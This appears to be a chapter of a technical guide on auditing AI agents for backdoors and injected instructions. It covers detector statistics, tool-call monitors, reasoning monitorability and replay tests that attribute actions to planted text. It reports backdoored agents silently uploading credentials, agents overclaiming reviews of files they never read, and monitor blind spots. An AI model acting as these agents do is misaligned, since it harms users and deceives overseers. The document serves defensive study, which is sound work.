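where $\pi$ is the share of models that are compromised, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. If 1 model in 1,000 is compromised, about 1% of alarms are correct. Nobody knows the real share for models on public download sites, so nobody can say how much an alarm there is worth.

The detector is still useful. In the first example, a model that passes has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, down from 1 in 100. An alarm is also much more likely to be correct when other evidence already points to a compromise. If an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of being compromised, perhaps because it uploaded someone's credentials, an alarm raises that to about 90%. A company that scans thousands of downloads should expect to investigate many uncompromised models, and should budget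 for a slower second check before it accuses anyone.

This all assumes that the published rates apply to the models being scanned. Reese and colleagues tried four detectors that had perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models on a test set where triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' performance varied widely and at worst was roughly as good as guessing.

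False-positive rates are often the less certain of the two, because researchers tend to build many backdoored models and collect only a few clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 sleeper agents and 13 clean models, and it raised no false alarms. With the formula that the previous section used for clean test runs, the highest false-positive rate consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

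$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21.$$

Suppose such a scanner detects 90% of compromised models and 1 model in 100 is compromised. Every alarm is correct if its true false-positive rate is zero, but only about 4% are correct if the rate is 21%. A test on 13 clean models can't distinguish these cases. To lower the upper bound on the false-positive rate to 1%, the scanner would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm, and even then only about half of its alarms might be correct.

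### Thousands of candidate triggers

Auditors who don't know the trigger have to try many candidates, and each one could cause a false alarm. If an auditor tests 5,000 candidate words at 5% significance on a model with no backdoor, about 250 will seem to work. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates, which lowers it from 5% to 0.001% for each word. At that level, distinguishing a 19% rate from a 27.2% rate takes about 1,460 responses per word, or 7.3 million in total.

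Testing in two stages reduces the total to about 2.4 million responses. The auditor first collects 415 responses for every word and keeps the words that pass at 5%. The auditor then uses fresh tasks to collect about 1,100 new responses for each of the roughly 250 remaining words, with the stricter threshold now divided by 250. However, a real trigger has to pass both stages, so if it has an 80% chance of passing each one, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

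Even with these precautions, a blatant backdoor takes few runs to detect. If an agent normally uploads credentials in at most 1% of runs, the chance of three uploads in three runs is at most one in a million. The *SilentCall* agents upload almost every time the trigger is present, so the result would remain significant under the strictest correction after a few runs. Subtle payloads, such as code that is slightly worse than usual, take many more runs to detect.

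Another solution is to run the entire search on clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner keeps its ten most promising candidates and flags the model if any of them crosses the threshold, which gives each clean model ten chances to be flagged wrongly. The 13 clean models went through the same selection, so the false-alarm result already accounts for those ten chances.

### When a second test helps

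After an alarm, an auditor will want to run a second test. Suppose it has the same 91.4% detection rate and 9.7% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the example with 10,000 models, it would confirm about 84 of the 91 correct alarms and only 93 of the 960 false ones. The chance that a model flagged by both tests is compromised would then be 47%, up from 9% after one test. If the second test flags exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at 9%. If it repeats half of the false alarms, the chance is about 15%.

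Here, two tests are independent if a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely among uncompromised models, and the same holds for misses among compromised models. Two scanners that look for the same statistical oddity in the weights will probably both flag a model that has the oddity for a harmless reason. A weight scan and a record of the agent's behavior have less in common, although an unusual round of fine-tuning could set off both.

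In nine rounds of the IARPA program, the average correlation between pairs of detectors ranged from about 0.68 to 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. Reese and colleagues warn that combining such similar detectors may amplify their errors. The correlations alone don't prove that the detectors shared errors, because they include the backdoored models, and two detectors that are usually right will usually agree. But the combinations held up worse than the best single detectors on held-back models. In another analysis, combinations of several teams' detectors outperformed those built from a single team's, as one would expect if teams with different methods make different mistakes.

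An auditor can check for shared errors by running both tests on models known to be clean. If each test has a false-positive rate of 9.7% and their errors are independent, both should flag the same model in about 9 of 1,000 cases. If both flag 50, the second alarm adds much less evidence than an auditor would expect from its published rates.

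## Comparing an agent's actions with its task and its own account

An auditor who suspects hidden instructions can usually start with the agent's tool calls, which anyone running the agent can record. For each call, the auditor asks whether it is dangerous in itself and whether the user's request warrants it. Deleting a folder is dangerous, but it is warranted if the user asked the agent to clear out old builds. Hardly any request warrants sending credentials to an unknown address. The auditor then compares the calls with the agent's final reply, looking for risky actions that the reply leaves out.

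### Recording what the agent did

The harness has to write the log, since a list of actions compiled by the agent is just another self-report. A harness's log can also be wrong. TAU-bench, a test for customer-service agents, grades an agent by replaying the correct actions through the same software the agent used, and this software added the replayed actions to the agent's list. HAL, a public leaderboard, then stored the combined list as the agent's actions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that 68% of 2,334 public records from the airline tasks contained the grader's actions. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed a complete set of correct ones. Anyone auditing these records for unexplained actions would have attributed the grader's actions to the agents, so each line of a log needs to identify the program that wrote it.

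When an agent delegates work to subagents, an auditor with only the main agent's log could also miss a subagent's actions, such as an upload. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that commercial coding agents store subagents' activity in different ways, and had to gather those records before judging what an agent had read.

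A dangerous command can also be spread over several lines of the log. If an agent writes a script in one call and runs it in another, the second call may look like a routine build step, so the auditor has to read the script as well.

### Is the call dangerous, and did the user ask for it?

Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor for their credential-stealing agents. First, a small classifier with 66 million parameters rates each tool call in isolation as safe, warning or critical, in about 4 milliseconds. For each critical call, a general-purpose language model then reads the preceding conversation and judges whether the user's request warrants the call.

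The test covered 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were the upload and 6,826 were legitimate. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. Some of these were harmless, such as a command that lists open files. Others, such as installing a scheduled job or changing permissions on a shared drive, are risky, and only the conversation shows whether they are justified. With the judge added, the monitor still caught every upload, and its false-positive rate fell to 1.73%. The average delay was about half a second per call.

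The 100% detection rate covers only one payload, because all 3,181 uploads were the same command placed in different conversations. How many other payloads the monitor would catch is unknown, so Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval. The result is stronger because the classifier was not trained on this payload.

The surrounding conversation did cause a smaller judge to let through two uploads that the classifier had correctly flagged. Both times the user was asking about credentials for Amazon's S3 storage service, so the theft used the same kinds of commands as the user's task. In one case the judge wrote that the call involved no credentials or outside destinations, which was false. A larger judge blocked both uploads, but its explanation for another correct block named a destination that wasn't in the call. Auditors should therefore check a monitor's explanation against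 the log before repeating it.

At a false-positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day sets off about 17 false alarms:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.0173 \approx 17.$$

If it also makes one malicious upload that day, about 1 alarm in 18 is real. The 5,851 real coding sessions analyzed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) averaged 61 tool calls each. A session of that length has about a two in three chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the monitor's errors are independent.

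A second judge could reduce the number of false alarms. When each ran alone on every call, two of the judges wrongly flagged 505 and 435 of the 6,826 legitimate commands. Both flagged 113 of the same commands, compared with about 32 if their errors were independent. The two judges therefore make some of the same mistakes, but blocking a call only when both flag it would still remove most of the false alarms. It would also let through the two uploads that the smaller judge missed.

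Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar two-stage check in everyday use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full check 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate for dangerous actions, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task. With so few real cases, the full check's true miss rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

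In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorized the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could let a hidden instruction through if the action it called for resembled something the user had loosely asked for.

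Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue for its actions. It also removes the results of tool calls, since injected content would arrive there. It keeps the user's messages because a version without them blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Without the tool results, the classifier can't determine why the agent made a call. It would block an upload of credentials whether a backdoor, a malicious web page or a mistake caused it. Finding out whether planted text caused the call requires a different test.

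People did this checking much less well than the classifier in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Pallakonda and colleagues had predicted. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of the requests they see, so they may not be reading very closely either.

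### Comparing the log with the reply

To compare a log with a reply, the auditor matches each claim in the reply to a tool call, then looks at the claims and tool calls left unmatched. Many tool calls will usually be left over. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed, the agent's final reply referred to only about one action in eleven, and the share was about the same whether or not someone later had to correct the agent's work. A reply that leaves out most of what the agent did is therefore normal, and usually welcome, since most readers don't want a list of every file search.

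Ordinary agents also claim to have done work they didn't do. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the logs to see whether each agent had read at least one line from every file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. The prompts gave the agents no reason to mislead anyone. An auditor who took any mismatch between log and reply as a sign of a hidden instruction would have flagged 55% of all 1,140 runs.

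An agent that overclaims reports actions that aren't in the log, whereas the *SilentCall* agents take actions that their replies don't mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found another innocent mismatch: the further an agent's actions had strayed from its original plan, the more closely its reply resembled that plan. An auditor looking for covert behavior can set aside most of these mismatches and concentrate on dangerous calls that the request didn't warrant and the reply doesn't mention.

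How much does silence about such a call add? It depends on how often an innocent agent would be silent about the same call:

$$\frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{trained to be silent})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{not trained to be silent})}$$

If innocent agents omit ten actions in eleven, this ratio is at most 1.1 and the auditor learns almost nothing from the silence. But that average includes trivial file searches. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the unmodified model the same conversation, with the upload and its result already in it, the model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses. The backdoored agents never mentioned it with randomness turned off, and mentioned it in fewer than 0.4% of cases at any randomness setting. For the upload, the ratio is therefore at least 10, which is substantial evidence that the agents had learned to be silent about it.

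An auditor can apply this method to a real incident by giving the log to an unmodified model and having it write the final reply many times. The method works best on short conversations like these, because an honest model might also fail to mention an upload in a session with hundreds of calls. Such an omission also doesn't prove that anyone rewarded the agent for hiding things. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their agents began leaving out such actions without any such reward.

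Matching claims to actions by hand is slow, but a language model doing it instead may be too quick to accept the agent's account. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder judged unsupported by the log. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

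### Finding the upload without its trigger

The runtime monitor can't detect the *SilentCall* backdoor until the agent tries to use it. Pallakonda and colleagues also tested three ways to check a model in advance without knowing the trigger, which is the year 2026.

One is to run the model at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. A model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and picks it with probability

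$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If one token is 10,000 times less likely than another at $T = 1$, it is only 100 times less likely at $T = 2$. A rare first step toward the payload can therefore become common enough to see.

The six backdoored versions produced the upload on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests without the trigger when randomness was turned off, and on 2.06% to 4.12% at temperature $T = 2$. The matched controls never produced it in 12,000 trials. Versions that responded more exactly to the trigger produced the upload less often without it, but all six did so often enough to be distinguished from the controls.

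If the leak rate is 2%, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss the payload is $0.98^n$:

$$0.98^{200} \approx 1.8\%, \qquad 0.98^{1000} \approx 0.0000002\%.$$

Two hundred samples would probably be enough, and a thousand almost certainly would. The samples should come from many different requests, because the leak may be more common on some than on others.

Pallakonda and colleagues recognized the upload by searching for its exact text, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The auditor could use the runtime monitor instead. Out of 1,000 samples, about 20 would contain the payload, and at the monitor's usual false-positive rate about 17 others would raise false alarms. If the 20 uploads all went to the same address, sorting the alarms by destination would make them obvious. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using their classifier this way but haven't tested it on other payloads. False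 alarms might also be more common than usual, since models write worse commands at high temperatures. One version chose the right tool call 90% of the time with randomness turned off but only 69% at $T = 2$.

A second check compares the suspect's weights with those of the base model it came from. Since all fine-tuning changes the weights, the auditor needs the matched control here too. For each block of weights, Pallakonda and colleagues computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

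$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x) \right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of weights no larger than $x$. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They then took the largest value across all blocks. For the smaller model it was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 for the control, a ratio of 2.2. For the larger model the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of about 1.5.

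Part of this gap comes from the backdoored models' longer training. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after the same number of training steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. The second is below the 1.3 cutoff that separates the fully trained models. There was only one control at each size, so it isn't clear how much two models without backdoors would differ. The auditor also has to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and the publisher may not describe this truthfully. A site that hosts models could demand the training details and build a control, but an ordinary user couldn't. Other methods inspect a model's internals without a matched control.

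The third check, running standard benchmarks, failed because benchmarks average over ordinary questions, on which a backdoored model behaves like a clean one. Pallakonda and colleagues ran four, covering truthfulness, social bias and needless refusals, to see whether poisoning had damaged the model's general behavior. On the truthfulness benchmark, the larger backdoored model scored 55.6 and its control 55.3. The original model had scored 67.0, so ordinary fine-tuning caused the drop, but an auditor without the control might have blamed the backdoor. On the refusal benchmark, the backdoored models did slightly better than their controls. On one bias benchmark, the larger backdoored model scored 84.6 and its control 92.3, but a single control run can't show whether that gap is more than chance.

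All of these results come from two sizes of one model family, Qwen3, with one trigger and one payload.

### Payloads that look like ordinary work

A credential upload stands out because it needs its own tool call. An agent that writes subtly insecure code only has to save a file, just as it would for secure code. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's automatic mode, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because users can review them later through version control. To detect insecure code, the auditor has to examine the code itself.

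AI code reviewers can help, but they make many mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that telling a reviewer to look for whatever the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of defects it caught from 33 to 67 out of 110, over eight readings of each program. The share of correct programs that it wrongly flagged at least once also rose, from 16.0% to 36.7%.

These errors make it much harder to compare code written with and without a suspected trigger. Suppose the reviewer flags a share $d$ of flawed programs and a share $f$ of sound ones. If the trigger raises the true share of flawed programs from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the share that the reviewer flags rises by only

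$$(d - f)(r_1 - r_0).$$

With $d = 0.609$ and $f = 0.367$, a true rise from 19% to 29% appears as a rise from about 41.3% to 43.7%. By the sample-size formula from the DeepSeek example, detecting the change would take about 6,500 programs per condition with this reviewer, compared with about 285 with a perfect one. The extra detections are still useful because the original instructions would shrink the difference even more.

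Having the reviewer prove each flaw with a failing test may help, but the tests can be wrong too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* warns that checking whether the code also fails newly generated tests doesn't reliably expose a bad test. Recording which flaw the reviewer names also helps, because the reviewer may reject a sabotaged program for an unrelated reason. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude 5.5 models as reviewers, scores this separately. It included only 35 correct patches, so its false-positive rates are imprecise. Even a reviewer that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of about 8%.

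Slanted advice is even harder to detect because there is often no correct answer to check it against. If a shopping assistant recommends one of two similar laptops, one reply doesn't show whether a hidden instruction told it to favor that brand. An auditor can look for a pattern by asking the same question many times, then swapping the brand names but not the specifications. If the recommendation changes with the name, the assistant favors the brand. But it might have learned that preference from reviews in its training data, so the swap can't show that anyone planted it. The test can also miss a preference that appears only with certain users. The models that Lamerton and Roger built would pass a test like this if the simulated user never expressed extreme political views.

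### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes that the year is 2026 and that it should therefore upload the credentials, the auditor has a suspected trigger and a suspected payload, and can test them by changing the year and running the request again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should monitor this text for signs of intent to misbehave, but warns that the ability to do so may not last and that some misbehavior would go unnoticed.

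Sometimes the payload shows up as a sudden change in the model's reasoning. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly recognizes a stop sign, but a trigger makes it reverse that conclusion partway through its reasoning and give the wrong answer. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a defense that checks whether each reasoning step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and marks the first one that doesn't. This check can find faulty reasoning even when the final answer looks harmless. Models with no hidden instructions also make bad inferences, though, so a break in the logic is only a reason to investigate.

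Reasoning that looks normal is much weaker evidence than a confession. The stop-sign study notes that earlier researchers had built backdoored models that produced apparently harmless reasoning and then gave the attacker's chosen output. Many sessions also contain little or no reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed contained any, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the logs held summaries rather than the full text.

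Newer models may also reveal less in what they write. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies some likely causes. Better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing anything down, and later training can give them more control over what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

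Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models' reasoning more useful for predicting their behavior on three safety benchmarks, including in models that had not lost this property. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade a particular one. But someone who publishes a backdoored model has no reason to use this method, and an auditor will often have to work with whatever reasoning the model produces. A tool-call classifier that never reads the agent's reasoning, like the one Anthropic built, can still block a dangerous call when the reasoning contains no sign of it.

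## Testing whether injected content caused an action

A monitor can block an upload without anyone learning why the agent attempted it. If the agent had read a web page or an email beforehand, an auditor can test whether text in it caused the attempt by removing that text and rerunning the agent from the same point.

Reading the log more closely is a poor way to test whether injected content caused an action. An agent may read an email containing a suspicious sentence and do something suspicious ten minutes later for an unrelated reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a cause can't be told from a coincidence using only a finished transcript. Language models also do badly at finding causes in logs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a best accuracy of about 14% on a benchmark for identifying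 which step made an agent fail.

### Removing the passage and running the agent again

1. Save the context as it stood after the agent read the passage and before it acted, along with the files, accounts and databases that its tools could change.
2. Swap any tool that affects the outside world for a stand-in, so that twenty reruns don't send twenty emails.
3. Make a second copy that differs only in the suspected passage. Put harmless text of about the same length in its place, since a shorter context could itself change the agent's behavior.
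4. Run both versions many times, in random order and with the same settings.
5. Count how often the action occurs in each version, using a rule written down beforehand.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to compare delivery times on three suppliers' websites. The agent does, but also emails the user's customer list to an address that appears in tiny print on one of the pages. An auditor reruns the job 20 times with the tiny print and 20 times with an ordinary paragraph about packaging in its place. The agent sends the list in 18 of the runs with the tiny print and 1 of the runs without it.

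Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this lopsided if the passage made no difference and the 19 emails fell among the 40 runs at random:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{18}\binom{20}{1} + \binom{20}{19}\binom{20}{0}}{\binom{40}{19}} \approx 0.00000006$$

The factor of 2 accounts for equally lopsided splits in the other direction. The result is far below 0.001, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A handful of runs wouldn't be enough, because even 3 out of 3 with the passage and 0 out of 3 without it gives $p = 0.1$.

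The passage raised the rate of the action from 5% to 90%, a difference of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.93. If the passage never prevents an email that the agent would otherwise have sent, the estimated probability that it caused the original email is about $0.85 / 0.90 \approx 94\%$. The one run without the passage in which the agent still sent the list is also worth examining, because something else in the context may be prompting the action.

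The runs with the passage still in place are needed because agents often behave differently on a second try. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset of agent failures in which running the agent again, with nothing fixed, repaired 6.9% of them. In the invented example, the agent would have failed to send the list in about one in ten reruns even with the passage still there. If an auditor deleted the passage, ran the agent once and saw no email, the agent might not have sent one in that run anyway.

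### Getting back to the same starting point

A saved copy of an agent's environment can seem complete yet omit something that affects the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored them from copies that a computer comparison showed to be exact. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. The restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the agent's place in the sequence of random numbers that determines which tool calls fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

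The five restored copies of each state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. An auditor has to compare an unedited rerun with the original log. If both versions in a removal test start from the same faulty copy, comparing them is still fair, but the result may not describe the incident under investigation. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the script's final result never changed and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences affect what a model does.

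It may be impossible to repeat a run exactly on a model hosted by another company, because the model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero. Shah recommends reporting how often an unedited rerun chooses the same action. Shah also found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated its output exactly.

The test also has to start from a state saved before the agent acted on the injected text. Suppose the tiny print told the agent to save a script and run it later. If the auditor saves the state after the agent has written the script, deleting the tiny print leaves the script on the disk, and the agent may run it anyway. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the tiny print didn't cause the action.

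### Narrowing down many passages

An agent may have read dozens of documents before it acted. Testing 64 documents by removing one at a time, with 20 runs for each, would take 1,280 runs. Removing half of them at once is quicker. If the action stops, the cause is in the removed half; otherwise, it is in the half that remains. Repeating the test on the half that contains the cause finds a single responsible document in six rounds, or about 120 runs.

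Finding out when the agent committed to an action also helps, because nothing it read afterwards can have caused that action. Shah does this by going back to each step, letting the model choose again and running the agent forward from there many times. In one of his examples, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision.

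Rerunning the agent from an early, irrelevant step also changes the outcome, because the agent gets another chance at every later step. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show which step contained the decision, so Shah looks for the latest step from which rerunning still clearly changes the outcome.

Halving goes wrong when passages interact. If two pages carry the same instruction, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to have caused the action. If one page contains the instruction to email the list and another contains the address, removing either one stops the email, so each appears to be the only cause. The auditor can detect both situations by running the agent with both passages, with each one alone, and with neither.

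With more than two suspects, one way to divide the responsibility is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Start with none of the passages, add them back in some order, and record how much each one raises the rate of the action. Then average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages, $S$ is the set of passages that come before passage $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the rate of the action when only those passages are present. Shah applied the same calculation to an agent's steps. In a synthetic test where a failure required two particular steps to go wrong together, his estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91. He checked the method only on synthetic examples with known answers.

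Shapley values give two passages half the credit each, whether both are needed to cause the action or either is enough. Removing one passage prevents the action only if both are needed, so the auditor should keep a record of how often the action occurs with each combination of passages.

### Hiding the user's task instead

The test also works in reverse, by removing the user's request. If a web page has hijacked an agent, the agent's next action depends mainly on the page, so the agent should take the same action even without the request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector based on *masked re-execution*.

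Before each action, MELON runs the model a second time with the retrieved text, but replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." MELON saves the tool calls from these masked runs and raises an alarm when the real run proposes a similar one. It saves them because the real agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the masked agent starts the attacker's immediately.

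Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office agents, with 629 attack cases. Averaged over four kinds of attack on GPT-4o, MELON cut the attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without any attack from 80.4% to 68.0%, and roughly doubled the number of model calls.

MELON works better when it compares only tool calls. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the wording of the replies, the strongest attack succeeded 17.33% of the time instead of 0.95%, since two runs can describe the same action in different words. But comparing only tool calls also means that MELON can't detect an attack that needs no tool. Of 66 missed attacks they examined, 48 worked through the reply alone, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In ten others, the real agent reused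 information it already had while the masked agent fetched it again, so their calls didn't match.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the user's task and weakens the retrieved text. It rewrites commands as descriptions, so "send the report" becomes "the text contains a request to send the report." AttriGuard allows a tool call if the agent still proposes it after reading the weakened text, and blocks it if the call disappears. If the agent proposes the same tool with different details, another model decides. This is close to a removal test with one run per version, which is fast enough to use before every action but doesn't provide enough data to estimate a rate.

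He and colleagues ran both detectors on AgentDojo against four established kinds of attack. The times are averages for one of the four.

| | No defense | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 57.6% | 54.4% | 67.4% |
| Seconds per task | 11.5 | 16.6 | 32.4 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | |
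| Attacks that succeeded | 15.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Seconds per task | 14.2 | 29.5 | 41.2 |

MELON did much worse on Llama here than in its own paper, where an average of 1.27% of attacks succeeded on the same model. The two sets of attacks only partly overlap, which may explain some of the gap. AttriGuard's apparent improvement on Gemini is nine more tasks out of 92 and could easily be chance. None of these attacks was tailored to the detector, and a tailored one succeeds more often.

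*AgentSentry* (2026) describes a detector that combines the two approaches. It replays the agent with the user's task either shown or masked and with the retrieved text either original or cleaned up, which makes four versions, and repeats them without letting any action take effect. An auditor investigating an incident could use the same design. In the simplest cases, the action would occur in these versions:

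| What drives the action | Task and passage | Task only | Passage only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An instruction in the passage | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The request, with a detail from the passage | Yes | No | No | No |
| A backdoor triggered by something else, such as the date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In practice, results will be rates rather than a clean yes or no. A backdoor can also produce the pattern in the second row. If the passage contains the backdoor's trigger, such as the word "Reykjavik", removing the passage stops the action even though the instruction is in the model's weights and not in the passage. Rewording the passage can help tell the two cases apart, because an injected instruction usually still works in other words, while a backdoor may not activate without its trigger word. The auditor can also give the same context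 to an unrelated model. If that model takes the same action, a backdoor is unlikely. If it doesn't, the original model may have a backdoor, or the unrelated model may be better at ignoring injected text.

### When the user asked the agent to follow the email

Suppose a user writes, "Please do what Priya's email asks," and the email asks the agent to send a report to a printing company. The agent sends it. If an auditor deletes the email and reruns the agent, it doesn't send the report. If the auditor reruns it with the email restored, but hides the user's request and tells the agent to carry out any instructions it finds, it sends the report. Both tests correctly show that the email caused the action, but the agent was only doing what the user asked.

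MELON raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In every case, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu et al. argue that these are real security risks because nobody checks what is on the list. That is a fair reason to warn the user, but it is not evidence that the agent is following a hidden instruction. He et al. excluded such cases from their tests, along with attacks that need no tool. Together, these exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

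Causal tests run into trouble even when the user delegates only part of a task to the agent. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 matched cases to study this. For example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and either types her account number or has the agent look it up with a banking tool. The transfer is identical and the user wants it both times. The paper scores how much the action depended on the user's words and how much on outside text by removing each source in turn.

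Looking the number up made the transfer seem more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. With one model, this moved the average score by 1.18, and changing the recipient to someone the user hadn't chosen moved it by only another 0.53. A cutoff that flagged no authorized actions would have caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with that model and 18 of 48 with the other.

AttriGuard had similar difficulty with these cases when the outside text conflicted with the user's request. It blocked 113 of 240 authorized actions and 87 of 240 unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It was more useful in complete runs of 14 ordinary benchmark tasks, where it reduced the number of runs with the unauthorized outcome from 17 of 70 to 2. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent usually went on to do what the user wanted. But in the nine cases where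 it blocked an authorized action, the agent never completed that action.

A causal test can't replace reading what the user asked for, because the auditor still has to decide whether the request covers the action. It also helps to test each instruction in an email separately. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in an email from Priya. Her visible message contains a request to send the report to the printer, and a line of white text contains an instruction to send the payroll file to the same address. The user delegated only what they could see, so sending the report was a legitimate part of the job. If the auditor deleted only the white text and the agent no longer sent the payroll file, that would show the agent had been following a hidden instruction.

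### Instructions that stay in memory

Microsoft's February 2026 report on "AI recommendation poisoning" described companies that were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in people's assistants. Such a button opens the assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies, mostly by looking at links in emails. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal groups.

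These are counts of attempts. Microsoft notes that the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors reported earlier.

Microsoft imagines a finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends Relecloud, a fictional company. Weeks earlier, the chief had clicked a summary button on a blog post, and the assistant had saved an instruction to recommend Relecloud.

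An auditor who tests only the pages that the assistant read today will miss an instruction saved in its memory. In an invented example, the assistant recommends Relecloud in 17 of 20 runs with today's pages and 16 of 20 without them. The pages make almost no difference, but the assistant could still be following a hidden instruction, because both sets of runs loaded the same memory. When the auditor removes both the pages and the saved instruction, the recommendation appears in only 4 of 20 runs. The drop from 16 to 4 gives $p \approx 0.0004$, so the instruction was the main cause.

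Masked re-execution could also miss an instruction planted in memory. MELON's masked run keeps only the text that tools have returned. If the harness loads memory as part of the user's preferences, masking would hide the planted instruction along with the task, and the agent wouldn't repeat the recommendation.

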